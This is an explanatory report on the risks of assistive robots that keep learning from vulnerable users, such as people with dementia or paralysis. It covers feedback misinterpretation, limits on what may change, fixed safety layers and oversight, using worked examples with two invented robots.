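# Risks of continual learning from vulnerable users in assistive robots

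## Assistive robots that keep learning after delivery

An assistive robot is a physical machine that helps a person with daily living, movement, communication or therapy. Some of these robots keep adapting to their users after delivery by using data gathered during use to change a model or its settings. Engineers call this continual learning.

*The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support* (O'Brien, 2026), published by the Associated Press in June, describes a robot that helps a couple at home in Durham, New Hampshire. Brian Marquis, 59, has dementia and has lived with a traumatic brain injury since a car crash in 2012. His wife Brenda, also 59, uses a motorised wheelchair and looks after him. Several times a day, a wheeled Stretch 4 robot that the couple call Robbie rolls into the living room and asks him, for instance, whether he wants to exercise now, yes or no. If he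 says yes, its screen plays an exercise video. It also reminds him about meals, water, medicine and his evening routine, and prompts him to wash once he has gone into the bathroom. A University of New Hampshire laboratory runs the robot, a model that sells for nearly $30,000, with federal research money. Brenda said it had freed her from hours of daily work, and that she can now leave her husband with it while she buys groceries.

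Robbie does not appear to learn from Brian's answers. O'Brien describes a programmed care protocol, which hangs on the couple's wall. *Systematic Co-Design of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Innovations for Healthy Aging* (Arthanat, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the laboratory's own account of its system, supports this reading. It covers five other couples, who tried an earlier Stretch model at home for between one and six months. The software combines sensor readings, a map of the home and the household's instructions into a picture of the current situation. A planner then decides whether a reminder or other service is due, and a behaviour tree (a branching set of programmed steps) carries it out. When something worked badly, the researchers changed it. Reminders at fixed times suited one household poorly, so the team tied them to events such as waking up. In another home, a man struggled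 with the speed of a video, so the team adjusted its pace. The robots changed a good deal over the trial, but a person decided on each change, and the team first tested the riskiest one, a warning for someone likely to fall on getting out of bed, in the laboratory. With continual learning, the software would make some of these changes without a person deciding on each one.

### What each kind of robot could learn

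A feeding arm, fixed to a table or a wheelchair, lifts food to the mouth of someone who cannot do so. An obvious thing for it to learn is when to offer each bite. *WAFFLE* (2025) describes a model trained to estimate this from wearable sensors, which pick up cues that human carers (family members or paid workers, not clinical staff) watch for, such as head movements, chewing and speech. The diner sets a threshold that controls how readily the arm offers a bite. Diners can also ask for changes directly. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) summarises an earlier system, FEAST, in which a language model turns a diner's spoken or typed requests into changes to the arm's behaviour tree.

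Exoskeletons are powered frames worn on the legs or arms. An exoskeleton could learn the wearer's walking rhythm and how much force to add at each joint, mostly from its own motion sensors and with little conversation. Brain-controlled robots translate electrical activity from the scalp or the brain itself into commands for a robotic arm or a wheelchair. The technical case for learning during use is perhaps strongest for these robots, because the signals shift from day to day and a fixed translation becomes less accurate.

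Mobile robots such as Stretch fetch and carry objects and give reminders. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) concerns three preferences that such a robot might learn: how fast it should move, how often it should announce what it is doing, and how close it should come. People other than the care recipient can also teach a robot. For *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (2026), researchers recruited relatives, friends, nurses, therapists and doctors of older people to teach tasks to a pair of robot arms over three visits to a research home.

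Social robots work through conversation, gesture and companionship. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) lists routines, preferences and communication style among the things a social robot may learn about a user over repeated interactions. An interviewee in *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection* (2026) said "the robot should know if the person likes being told or asked".

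### The learning loop

PARO, a therapeutic robot baby seal, has had a learning loop for more than twenty years. *Effects of Robot-Assisted Activity for Elderly People and Nurses* (Wada, Shibata and colleagues, 2004), co-written by PARO's inventor, describes how the loop works. The same steps apply to any robot that learns from its user.

1. The robot acts. PARO moves a flipper or turns its head.
2. The person reacts, perhaps by stroking it.
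3. The software reads the reaction as feedback. PARO's sensors register the touch, and its software counts stroking as positive and beating as negative.
4. A setting changes. PARO's software adjusts the value that links the touch to the behaviour.
5. The next action differs. Behaviour with a higher value comes up more often, and PARO gradually fits its owner's preferences.

Feedback is anything the robot learns from, such as corrections, button presses, speech, facial expressions or continued use. Much of the danger lies in step 3. When a user strokes the robot, it shows that they like what the robot just did, but it isn't evidence that the robot did them good. A blow doesn't always mean dislike, either. PARO is a robotic seal developed by the Japanese institute AIST. According to AIST's page *PARO, the Neurological Therapeutic Medical Robot*, PARO shows no upset when a person with dementia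 hits it, because a negative reaction might bring on a crisis, but it does recoil when hit by a person with a developmental disorder. The developers chose these responses in advance, based on the user's diagnosis.

Step 5 matters because the robot's new behaviour determines which reactions it will see next. An early mistake can therefore keep the robot from seeing the evidence that would have corrected that mistake.

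### Locked software, updates and learning on the device

Locked software follows the same rules until its maker issues a new version, though it can still respond to circumstances. Robbie's washing prompt, for example, waits until Brian enters the bathroom, but the rule behind it doesn't change. Makers of exoskeletons and other devices sometimes advertise "adaptive" assistance, which can mean either a controller that reacts to each step by fixed rules or one whose rules change with use. A 2019 discussion paper from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives a good test for telling them apart, which is that after learning, the software may give a different output from the one the agency originally cleared for the same inputs.

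Periodic updates are an option between the two. The maker gathers data from many devices, trains and tests a new version in-house, and then sends it out. The software is locked between updates. In the United States, a maker can prepare for such changes with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which the FDA authorises together with the device. The maker can then make the changes covered by the plan without the new submission they would otherwise need.

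When an assistive robot keeps learning on the device, the resulting changes usually affect only the robot in that home. A change limited to one person's or one site's device is called a local adaptation. After a few months, two robots of the same model may behave differently, and neither may match the baseline version, which is the software the maker tested and delivered. Someone therefore has to be able to compare the robot with its baseline and carry out a rollback, which returns it to an earlier version known to be safe. The robot's designers and supervisors should decide how much it may change without anyone's approval.

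Language models make these distinctions less clear. A companion robot that stores what a user tells it and later acts on that information is learning continually even if the underlying model never changes, because the stored record works as a setting. A robot that relies on an outside company's language model can also change when the company updates that model, without anyone in the home teaching it anything.

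### Why the user's situation matters

A vulnerable user is a person whose age, disability, illness or dependence makes it harder to give clear feedback, notice harm or object to it. Vulnerability depends on the person and the task, and can't be determined from age or a diagnosis alone. About 11% of adults report some cognitive decline, according to *Methods for Robot Behavior Adaptation for Cognitive Neurorehabilitation* (Kubota and Riek, 2021), so most adults, some of them old or disabled, do not. A man with paralysis may give precise spoken instructions and still be unable to push a spoon away. Brenda Marquis, who is disabled and cares for her husband, got the robot by writing to a robotics professor. The review *Considerations for designing socially assistive robots for older adults* (2025) cites tests in which older people completed tasks with both a more and a less autonomous robot,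 and generally preferred the mode that kept them actively involved.

Still, reactions from people who need care can be hard to interpret. In the New Hampshire homes, the robot's volume sometimes dropped, and television noise could drown out its prompts. One carer often watched the robot deliver a reminder and did nothing. Compliance improved after the researchers explained that the trial was about care as well as the robot's reliability. Software that recorded a lack of response as refusal would have been wrong in both cases.

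Users' abilities also change. Interviewees in the dementia study said that people in the early stages engage well with simple, familiar devices but that the ability to adapt to new ones declines later. A robot that keeps changing its behaviour relies on that ability. The opposite problem can occur after a stroke, when a person may regain movement while the robot keeps doing what it learned in the first weeks. Drift is a gradual change in the user, the signals or the robot's learned behaviour that makes earlier evidence of safety unreliable. It also complicates consent, since a person who agreed to the robot agreed to how it behaved at the time.

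Makers of consumer products rely on continued use as a sign that people like a product, but this sign is unreliable when people depend on the product. Someone who needs a robotic arm in order to eat will probably keep using it after it has become unpleasant, whereas they would stop using a music service they disliked. Carers come to depend on these robots too. Arthanat and colleagues found that when the robot failed at a task carers had handed over, they immediately had to take the task back, and some spoke of having to "baby-sit" the robot.

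Often nobody else is in the room with the robot and its user. Much of the robot's value to Brenda Marquis is that she can go out while it is with her husband. Carers in the New Hampshire study objected to cameras in bedrooms and bathrooms for privacy reasons, so the team used motion and door sensors there. That was reasonable, but it leaves little evidence to check if a robot starts behaving oddly in those rooms.

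The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026) reported a survey of 104 people aged 65 and over in which 31.7% worried about robots touching their bodies. In a companion survey, 115 nursing-home workers wanted robots most for moving and transferring people, which requires touch. A badly learned setting in a lifting robot can injure someone, whereas in a talking robot it may annoy or mislead. Designers therefore put a fixed safety layer beneath the learning, with limits on things such as speed, force and distance that learning cannot alter. Even a robot that is not meant to touch anyone can bump into people. When one New Hampshire participant found the robot's motion unpredictable, the team confined it to consistent paths, which left it little room to experiment.

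### What is on sale in 2026

Continual learning has reached the market mainly in social robots, where it shapes conversation, suggestions and gestures. AIST counts 4,000 PARO robotic seals in more than 30 countries. *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* (Inoue, Kono and colleagues, 2026) describes a seal that learns its name and becomes more affectionate with use. The month-long trial, which included 85 people with dementia in its final analysis, found a lower burden on carers when sessions were held three times a week rather than weekly. It did not measure what the seals had learned. Four or five residents shared each seal, so it is unclear whose preferences it would have picked up.

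ElliQ, a tabletop companion that resembles a desk lamp, is the other clear case. Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues (2026), who include the chief executive of its maker, Intuition Robotics, write in *Building a companion* that it changes its suggestions as it learns what the user does and doesn't want to do. Small (2026), in *‘She Makes Me Laugh’*, put the number of users in the thousands, and Washington State's Medicaid programme began paying for the robot in 2026. The company told Oitzman and Demaitre (2026), in *Negotiating independence*, that a final layer of hard-coded rules keeps ElliQ supportive and stops it from passing for a human. Most public information about how both products learn comes from people connected with their makers, and little of it covers how much one robot's behaviour changes over a year in one home.

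Among robots that touch or move people, learning during use is still almost entirely confined to research. Robotic prosthetics are a partial exception because, as Berlinger and colleagues note, they also learn from repeated use by one person. The experiments with arms and mobile helpers are small and often stop short of continual learning. WAFFLE's second evaluation had two participants with motor impairments, and the diner selects its threshold. The study of speed, announcements and distance had ten participants, left out feeding and direct handovers, and had a human operator control the robot's grasping. A Cornell University team came closer to everyday use by placing a feeding robot in a home for a month, according to The Korea Daily. Stretch 4 is on sale, but its manufacturer, Hello Robot, announced it as available to developers, so whether a given Stretch learns depends on what its buyer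 installs.

Medical device makers in general have been similarly cautious. Healthcare Dive reported in December 2024 that the AI devices then on the US market were locked, meaning they did not keep learning in use. PARO, a robotic seal, seems to be an exception, since it learns and, as Inoue and colleagues note, the FDA recognises it as a Class 2 biofeedback device. But a seal that learns to be more affectionate is a weak precedent for a robotic arm that feeds people. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reported that most manufacturers of AI-enabled devices do not use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), which set out planned changes to a device in advance.

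### Two invented robots

Because so few robots of this kind are in use, the worked examples are two invented ones. The numbers given for them are illustrations, not recommended limits.

| | Invented feeding arm | Invented exercise-prompting robot |
|---|---|---|
| User | A man of 46, paralysed below the neck, who speaks clearly | A woman of 81 with moderate dementia, who walks unaided and lives with her husband |
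| Task | Brings a spoon to his mouth from a wheelchair mount | Rolls up once a day, offers a ten-minute standing exercise and plays the video |
| What learning can change | Pause between bites, approach speed, where the spoon stops | Time of the prompt, its wording, number of repeats |
| Baseline version | 12-second pause, 8 cm per second, stops 3 cm from the lips | Prompt at 10:00, neutral wording, one repeat |
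| Feedback | Spoken corrections, head turns, an opening mouth | A spoken yes or no, silence, whether she follows the video |
| Fixed safety layer | Never above 12 cm per second; stops if contact force passes 3 newtons | Never above 30 cm per second; stays at least 1 metre away |

The man can say exactly what is wrong but cannot move out of the robot's way, while the woman can walk away whenever she likes but may not remember that the robot used to behave differently.

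A small calculation shows the loop at work in the invented exercise robot. Suppose it can prompt at 10:00 or at 15:00 and keeps a score for each time, as a running estimate of how likely she is to say yes. After each prompt it applies this rule:

new score = old score + 0.1 × (result − old score)

The result is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no or silence. Both scores start at 0.50, and the robot picks the time with the higher score, or the morning if they are tied. On the first day the television is on and she does not hear the question, so the morning score falls to 0.45. The next day the robot comes at 15:00 instead. She says yes, and the afternoon score rises to 0.55. Once she has said yes on ten afternoons, the afternoon score is about 0.83. The morning score is still 0.45 because the robot has not asked in the morning since the first day.

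Her husband is at home in the mornings and out most afternoons. Because she did not hear one question, the robot has moved her exercise to the afternoons, when there is usually nobody to see whether she is steady on her feet. It has stayed within its speed and distance limits throughout. A designer could make the robot try the morning again now and then so that it can correct its score, but some prompts would then come at a time it currently rates as worse.

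## Deciding what the robot may change by itself

The invented exercise robot moved its prompt to the afternoon because its designer had limited its speed and distance but left the time of day open to learning. Someone has to decide how much learning to allow for each thing a robot does. The options range from no learning to learning shared across all homes. The fourth level in the table involves the control policy, the learned program that turns what the robot senses into movement commands.

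| What may change | Benefit | Worst plausible failure | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The maker's tests still describe the robot | The user's condition changes, and help that once suited them becomes uncomfortable or unsafe | The user, a carer or a therapist, because familiar behaviour now fits badly |
| Preferences, set once and then fixed | The robot suits the person from the start, and anyone can read the settings | A wrong or outdated preference stays in force for months | A user who remembers the choice, or a carer who reads the settings |
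| A few settings, adjusted in use within bounds | The robot follows changes in tiredness, appetite or routine | A setting slides to the edge of its range for a bad reason and stays there | Anyone who compares the current values with the baseline version |
| The control policy, retrained after each use | The robot copes with obstacles its maker did not foresee | The arm makes a movement that nobody has tested, close to a face | The user, as it happens; later, only an engineer with recordings |
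| Learning pooled across many homes | A new user benefits from what others have taught | One bad lesson reaches every home, or common habits override an unusual person's needs | The maker, if it compares homes; each household sees only its own robot |

Users may notice less than the last column suggests. In *Are Preferences Useful for Better Assistance?*, Canal, Torras and Alenyà (2021) had robot arms bring an empty spoon to the mouths of 30 healthy adults aged 20 to 39, fit a shoe on them and help them into a jacket. Before each task, participants chose preferences such as how fast the arm should move and whether it should speak, then went through the task twice. Sometimes one run followed their preferences and the other went against them, and sometimes neither run used them. Participants correctly judged which of these had happened in 72% of cases overall and in 67% of cases for feeding.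 They were alert, knew they were looking for a difference and could compare two consecutive runs. Comparing is much harder for a person with dementia whose robot changes slightly every week.

### The case for adapting

People who need help with eating ask for robots that change. For *FEAST*, Jenamani, Silver and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 of them, including people with cerebral palsy, multiple sclerosis and spinal cord injury. Setting the robot up once was not enough, because the controls they preferred depended on whether they were eating with friends or watching television, how tired they were and, over longer periods, the course of their illness. They also wanted to understand any change and to stay safe while it happened.

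The feeding system based on these interviews allows only selected kinds of change, and software checks each change for safety before it takes effect. Two disabled members of the research team used it at home for a total of six meals over five days, with few interventions by the other researchers. Both reported more control over their meals than with a human carer.

A fixed controller can also become less suitable over a single day. Natividad and Yeow (2026), in *Human Centric Embodied Intelligence for Soft Wearable Robotics*, describe how this happens with wearable robots as the wearer tires, the device loosens, and the wearer's movements adjust to the help. A controller's suitability also depends on the user's skill. The review *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) describes a method that made a reaching and grasping task more efficient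 by giving novices more help and experts more manual control.

Users can make such adjustments themselves. In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016) let 17 people, four with spinal cord injuries, tune how much a robotic arm helped them, and all 17 settled on a level of help. The bite threshold in *WAFFLE* is a simpler case, since the diner adjusts a single number.

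Much of this evidence concerns changes that the user requested or made, so it is stronger support for letting users adjust a robot than for letting the robot adjust itself.

### Retraining after each use

In *Incremental Learning for Robot Shared Autonomy*, Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2024) tested retraining the control policy every time someone uses the robot. Their system, ILSA, uses shared autonomy, in which a person steers the robot while software supplies part of the movement. The user moves the arm in three directions with a game controller, and the software usually sets the angle of the hand.

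ILSA starts with 50 simulated movements for each task, none of which include obstacles. During use, it compares the direction the user is pushing with the direction the model would choose. If the two are within about 60 degrees (cosine similarity above 0.5), the arm follows the model. Otherwise, it pauses briefly, then follows the user if they keep pushing the same way.

These overrides become training data, but copying them exactly would teach the model to repeat its mistakes. In one task, the arm rose into a shelf that was missing from its training, and the user had to steer it down again. ILSA therefore replaces both the model's error and the user's correction with a straight line from where the error began to where the correction ended. To limit forgetting, it also keeps training on the old simulated movements and updates only the part of the network that interprets the scene.

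Twenty people with no experience of steering robots took part in the study. The paper does not report that any of them were disabled. They poured cereal into a bowl on top of a shelf and put a pill bottle away in a drawer, four times each. All twenty steered the arm unaided. Ten also used ILSA, and the other ten also used a static version of the model, which never retrained.

With ILSA, the average time for the cereal task fell from 92.1 to 47.9 seconds, and for the pill bottle from 82.0 to 52.7 seconds. By the fourth attempt, ILSA users were significantly faster than users of the static version on both tasks. The two groups had the same amount of practice and did not differ significantly when steering unaided, so familiarity doesn't explain the gap. Participants also found ILSA less mentally tiring than unaided steering, but in the cereal task they did not feel significantly more in control.

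This is good evidence that a robot can learn quickly from a few corrections. The setting was favourable, though, because anyone could see whether the cereal was in the bowl, and four attempts are too few to show what happens over hundreds. The straight-line repair also depends on users overriding the model deliberately, but someone with a tremor or spasms may do so by accident. Finally, the model learned about the shelf only after the arm had hit it, which would be an unacceptable way for a feeding arm to learn about a user's face.

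Tao and colleagues presented ILSA at the IROS robotics conference in October 2025. *Incrementally Learned Shared Autonomy and Intelligent Mode Switching for Assistive Teleoperation* (Tao, 2025) added a second system, LAMS, which uses a language model to automatically switch a controller between different kinds of movement and learns from the user's corrections.

*Assistron* (2026) describes a more recent system that works without retraining. The user's commands guide each movement as a large pre-trained model generates it, but the model stays frozen, so corrections don't change how the robot behaves later. Only able-bodied novices have tested the system, so its value to people with motor impairments is also unproven.

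### Learning across homes

Research on pooled learning is at an earlier stage. *COOPERA* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2025) simulates a robot that helps people with household tasks and receives feedback at the end of each day. In the hardest setting, the robot rotates among three people and three homes over nine days, to test whether lessons from one person help it with the next. Because a language model plays all the people, the experiment is safe and repeatable, but it can't show how pooled learning would affect someone who is frail or confused.

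Of two people who worked on FEAST, one leans forward to take a bite, while the other can barely move their head and needs the robot arm to place food inside their mouth. A model that learned mostly from people who lean forward could make the arm stop short of the second person's mouth. The maker has a chance to catch this before release if it sends out periodic updates, but not if lessons pass directly between homes.

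### The case for restraint

A more cautious approach is to ask people what they want, check the result and then keep it fixed. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, published in April 2026, tested this with ten adults with partial or complete paralysis. On a standard measure of independence, they averaged 48.1 out of 91 for physical tasks and 33.9 out of 35 for communication and social understanding. They watched videos of a robot helping to prepare a meal and said or typed what they thought.

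A language model then sorted each person's remarks into categories that occupational therapists use and inferred the person's preferences. It wrote these as fixed yes-or-no rules, such as normally keeping a medium distance but a larger one when approaching from the user's side. The rules can only select from preset values, and the robot's ordinary motion software still controls its movement. The system produces ten versions of the rules, and a second language model checks their structure. If all ten have faults, the system stops and refers the case to a person.

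Giving spoken or typed feedback took 6 minutes 16 seconds on average. Participants also tried choosing between pairs of robot behaviours, a common way to teach preferences. They completed about 41 of the 153 comparisons required before the researchers stopped them at 30 minutes, and they found it much more tiring than giving feedback. A questionnaire took 4 minutes 10 seconds, so a simple form may be enough when there are few choices.

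Two experts traced all 42 inferred preferences into the rules and found no errors. The researchers also planted faults in 360 sets of rules, and the checking model scored them with 97% accuracy. That check covers only structure, so a well-formed rule that made the robot too fast for a particular person would pass. The more important check came from three occupational therapists, who judged that the rules matched what people had asked for without posing physical or practical risks. Nobody has yet run the personalised rules on a real robot. The therapists also pointed out a drawback of keeping the rules fixed. Even as the user grew comfortable with the robot, it would keep announcing itself just as often unless someone asked for a change.

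Natividad and Yeow reach a similar position in their August 2026 review of soft wearable robots, such as assistive suits and gloves made of flexible materials. They find that current devices personalise themselves by adjusting a few parameters within bounds, and that "open-ended online retraining remains impractical". Wearers will tolerate only a few minutes of data collection, an updated model may forget what used to work, and a failed experiment acts directly on someone's limb. The review is selective rather than systematic, so this is an informed judgement about the field. That judgement is compatible with ILSA's results, since ILSA's arm moved objects and was not attached to anyone.

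### The fixed safety layer

Whatever the robot learns, a fixed safety layer can stand between the learned controller and the motors. It checks every command, passes on those that meet the limits and replaces any other with the nearest command that does. The formula is:

u\* = the command u that minimises ‖u − u_learned‖², among all commands that satisfy every limit

Here u_learned is the command from the learned controller, u\* is the command that reaches the motors, and ‖u − u_learned‖ is the distance between u and u_learned. *Safe and Effective Physical Human-Robot Interaction via Directional Kinetic Energy Limitation* (Zanella, Roozing and Califano, 2026) uses this method to limit the energy with which an arm approaches a person. The layer needs a model of the robot and a list of limits, but it doesn't need information about how the controller works, so it can stay the same while the controller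 learns.

A distance limit has to act early, because an arm that starts braking at the boundary will overshoot it. If h is the margin left before the limit, the general condition is:

dh/dt + γh ≥ 0

This means that the margin may shrink only slowly when little of it is left. For a spoon moving towards a mouth, h is the current distance minus the minimum distance, and it shrinks at the speed of approach. The condition becomes:

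approach speed ≤ γ × (distance − minimum distance)

The invented feeding arm already has limits of 12 cm per second and 3 newtons. The designer now adds a minimum distance of 2 cm from the lips, which the man closes by moving his head, and sets γ to 2 per second. The table shows what the layer does with four learned commands, with speeds in cm per second.

| Distance from lips | Learned command | Limit that applies | Command sent to the motors |
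|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 10 forward, 4 sideways | None: total speed is 10.8, and the approach limit is 2 × (10 − 2) = 16 | 10 forward, 4 sideways |
| 10 cm | 15 forward, 4 sideways | Total speed: 12 | 11.6 forward, 3.1 sideways |
| 5 cm | 10 forward, 4 sideways | Approach speed: 2 × (5 − 2) = 6 | 6 forward, 4 sideways |
| 2 cm | 5 forward | Approach speed: 2 × (2 − 2) = 0 | Stop |

In the third row, the layer removes only the excess forward speed, so the arm can still follow the man's head sideways. The force limit stops the arm once the measured force passes 3 newtons, and the layer then permits only movement away from him. That retreat matters because he can't push the spoon away.

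A robot that limits how its arm approaches still needs the force limit. When Zanella and colleagues moved an arm into a soft object, a layer that limited its approach cut the peak force from about 13.4 to 10.3 newtons. But a steady force of about 9 newtons remained with or without the layer, because it did not control how hard the arm pressed after contact.

The choice of limits also affects how useful the robot is. In another test, capping the energy of all the arm's motion cut its top speed from 0.61 to 0.14 metres per second. Capping only the motion towards the expected contact reduced it only to 0.56.

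The layer depends on accurate measurements. Zanella and colleagues told their arm in advance where contact would occur, and they tested the layer with a conventional controller rather than a learned one. A feeding arm, however, has to locate a moving mouth. One person in the FEAST interviews worried that the robot would keep moving food towards a spot after the person had turned away. In the invented example, if the camera placed the lips 2 cm too far away, the layer would let the spoon touch them. Designers should not let learning change these measurements or limits. Keeping both separate from learning can also affect which legal duties apply.

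### Harm within the limits

The limits above apply to one movement at a time, but an assistive robot can also do harm over weeks even if each movement is safe. If a robot that gives medicine reminders treats silence as a sign that a reminder was unwelcome, it could gradually stop reminding someone to take a tablet without ever moving too fast. The invented exercise robot could learn that its second request rarely gets a yes and stop repeating itself, so the woman would not exercise on days when she missed the first request.

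*Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025), a survey, argues that safety around people includes preventing injury, making the person feel safe, and limiting what the robot's sensors record. A robot could stay within its speed and force limits and still frighten the person or record more than it should.

Growing dependence is harder to see because each instance looks like good service. *PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) describes a robot that learns which jobs a person wants help with by observing what they do alone and what they ask it to do. It rates each job for demands such as reaching up or bending down, and retrains a small model on the past seven days of data before each new request. In a test with recorded videos, a user who had been asking for help with high objects said "help me with the laundry", and the system's most frequent suggestion was to fetch an item of clothing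 from the top of the dryer. Across three such scenarios, at least one of its top two suggestions met the researchers' criteria in 29 of 30 trials with the more thorough settings. The researchers have not yet tested it in a user study.

A robot that offers to reach for things would help someone whose shoulder will not recover, but it could harm someone who ought to practise reaching after an injury. Each offer that person accepts counts as another example of the robot doing the reaching, and after a week the robot drops the evidence that they used to do it themselves. It may then help so much that they lose the ability to reach.

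Designers can protect some of these things with another kind of fixed limit, such as requiring at least one exercise prompt a day, forbidding the robot from dropping a medicine reminder, or confining prompts to hours when someone else is at home. A carer or therapist still has to check that the person takes the tablet or does the exercise, because such rules guarantee only that the robot asks.

### Decisions for the two invented robots

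The feeding arm can safely adjust the length of its pauses within a range, because the man using it can say at once if a pause is too short. A badly chosen stopping point could press the spoon against his mouth, so the arm changes its stopping point only when he asks. The woman with dementia may not notice a change, so her robot can choose only among morning hours, when her husband is at home. Neither robot retrains its control policy at home, because adjusting a few settings provides most of the benefit and is much easier to check. All the figures are invented.

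| Behaviour | May the robot change it alone? | Limits | Who checks or approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Feeding arm** | | | |
| Pause between bites | Yes | 8 to 25 seconds | He notices during the meal; a carer can read the setting |
| Approach speed | It may slow down, but needs his agreement to speed up | 5 to 10 cm per second | He agrees aloud before any increase |
| Where the spoon stops | No, only at his request | 2 to 4 cm from the lips | He asks; a carer watches the next meal |
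| Control policy | No | Tested updates from the maker only | He agrees before installation |
| Fixed safety layer | No | 12 cm per second, 3 newtons, 2 cm from the lips | The maker, through a new tested version |
| **Exercise-prompting robot** | | | |
| Time of the prompt | Yes | 9:00 to 12:00 | Her husband |
| Wording | Yes, from an approved list | Five sentences | A therapist approves the list |
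| Number of repeats | Yes | One to three, never none | Her husband sees a weekly count |
| Whether to prompt, and which exercise | No | One prompt a day, ten minutes of standing exercise | A therapist decides with her and her husband |
| Control policy | No | Tested updates from the maker only | She and her husband agree before installation |
| Fixed safety layer | No | 30 cm per second, at least 1 metre away | The maker, through a new tested version |

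## Interpreting feedback from people with impairments

The hypothetical feeding arm may adjust the pause between bites without asking anyone. To do that well, it has to infer what the man wants from signals he sometimes gives by mistake. Designers usually account for mistakes with a standard formula that works for a healthy adult with a good joystick but can give badly wrong results for him.

### The usual assumption

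The formula assumes that the better an action serves what people want, the more often they choose it. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, examine how it behaves in assistive robot arms. In general form it reads:

P(u | θ) ∝ exp(β · R(u, θ))

- u is what the person does, such as a button press, a push on the arm or a whole demonstration.
- θ (theta) is what the person wants.
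- R(u, θ) is the reward, a score for how well action u serves someone who wants θ.
- β (beta) is how reliably the person picks the better action. At zero they choose at random, and at very high values they almost always choose the best.
- P(u | θ) is the probability that someone who wants θ will do u.
- ∝ means "is proportional to". To get a probability, the software divides exp(β · R) by the sum of the same quantity over every action it thinks the person could have taken. That list of actions is the choice set.

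The robot applies the formula in reverse, observing an action and then raising the probability it assigns to every θ that would have made that action likely. One mistake by the person therefore need not mislead the robot for long if β, the choice set and the reward are about right for that person, but impairments can make any of them wrong.

| Difficulty | What reaches the robot | What the formula gets wrong |
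|---|---|---|
| Tremor or spasms | Extra presses, or presses on the wrong switch | β is too high, so each press counts for too much |
| Fatigue, or medication wearing off | Clear signals at noon and poor ones in the evening | β changes during the day |
| A poor interface | A hard puff from someone who meant a soft one | u is not the action the person intended |
| Weakness or limited reach | The best movement the person can manage | The choice set includes movements the person cannot make |
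| Aphasia (loss of language, often after a stroke) | "Yes" from someone who means "no" | R links the word to the wrong wish |
| Memory loss | An answer to a question the person has partly forgotten | The answer may have little to do with θ |

One person can have several impairments. *Factors that Affect Personalization of Robots for Older Adults* (Stegner, Senft and Mutlu, 2024) draws on two field studies in a senior living facility. One resident's dexterity and mobility varied greatly depending on whether they had recently taken their medication. Another usually wore a hearing aid but sometimes left it off or let the batteries run out. Some residents spoke too unclearly for speech recognition to work.

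Input errors can come from the equipment as well as the person. The review *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* gives the example of a joystick that moves in two directions but must control an arm with seven joints. Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020), in *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, compared a joystick, a set of head switches and a sip-and-puff straw, which turns breaths into commands. When they limited the joystick and head switches to the same few commands as the straw, people performed worse with both.

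### Two presses on a switch

Suppose the man in the feeding-arm example has a switch on each side of his headrest to use when his mouth is full. He presses the left switch to ask for a longer pause and the right one to ask for a shorter pause. The designer tested the switches on colleagues, who hit the wrong one 5% of the time, and built that error rate into the software. The man hits the wrong one 35% of the time because of neck spasms and tiredness.

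He presses the right switch twice. If both wishes were equally likely beforehand, the odds that he wants a shorter pause are:

- with the assumed error rate: (0.95 / 0.05)² = 19² = 361 to 1
- with his real error rate: (0.65 / 0.35)² ≈ 1.86² ≈ 3.4 to 1

If choosing the right switch has a reward of 1 and choosing the wrong one has a reward of 0, the designer has set β at about 2.9 when it should be about 0.6. The software therefore calculates a 1 in 362 chance that the user wanted a longer pause, when the real chance is more than 1 in 5.

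Even 3.4 to 1 may be too high, because the calculation treats the presses as independent evidence. If one long spasm caused both, the second press adds no evidence and the odds are only 1.9 to 1.

He may also make more mistakes in one direction than the other. Suppose his head turns more easily to the right, so that he hits the wrong switch 60% of the time when he means left but only 10% of the time when he means right. His average error rate is still 35%, but a press on the right switch now favors right over left by 1.5 to 1 (0.90 / 0.60), while a press on the left switch favors left over right by 4 to 1 (0.40 / 0.10). A single value of β cannot represent this difference.

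A carer could estimate a user's error rate by asking him to press a named switch 20 times. Seven mistakes would suggest a rate of 35%, although with so few presses the true rate could be from about 15% to 59%. The carer should repeat the test at the end of a meal, when he is tired, and again as his condition changes.

### Inferring the signal the person meant

Gopinath and Argall's group built a more detailed, four-step version of this test into the control software. Their sip-and-puff straw recognised hard and soft sips and hard and soft puffs. Two of these signals moved the robot, and the other two switched which direction of movement the user controlled. Saliva in the straw, uneven breathing or stress could turn one signal into another.

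1. The person learns the controls. The software then shows commands and records which signal the person chooses for each, which measures how well they know the controls.
2. The software asks for a particular signal, such as a soft puff, and records what the straw registers. This measures how often the signal comes out differently from what the person intended.
3. During use, the software combines both measurements with an estimate of what the person is likely to want next, and finds the most probable command.
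4. If that command matches the signal, or the software is too uncertain, the signal goes through unchanged. Otherwise the software either blocks it or replaces it.

Step 3 uses this formula, in which a is the command the person wants, i is the signal they intend and m is the signal the straw measures:

P(a | m) ∝ P(a) × Σᵢ P(m | i) × P(i | a)

The sum covers every signal the person might have intended. P(i | a) comes from step 1 and P(m | i) from step 2.

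Ten people used the system to steer a simulated robot along set paths in 360 trials. They did best when the system replaced doubtful signals, finishing sooner, succeeding more often and reporting less effort. Compared with having no help, blocking the signals made them slower, because they had to work out the right signal themselves, but they still rated blocking easier to use.

The test favored the software, which was given the path and could therefore predict the next command fairly well. A feeding arm has no similar information about how long a pause its user wants. In simulations, the benefit also shrank when the simulated users knew the controls less well, so the method probably suits someone with a tremor better than someone who forgets what the controls do. If a learning robot replaces a user's signal and stores the replacement as feedback, it will be learning from its own guess, so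 it should keep the original as well.

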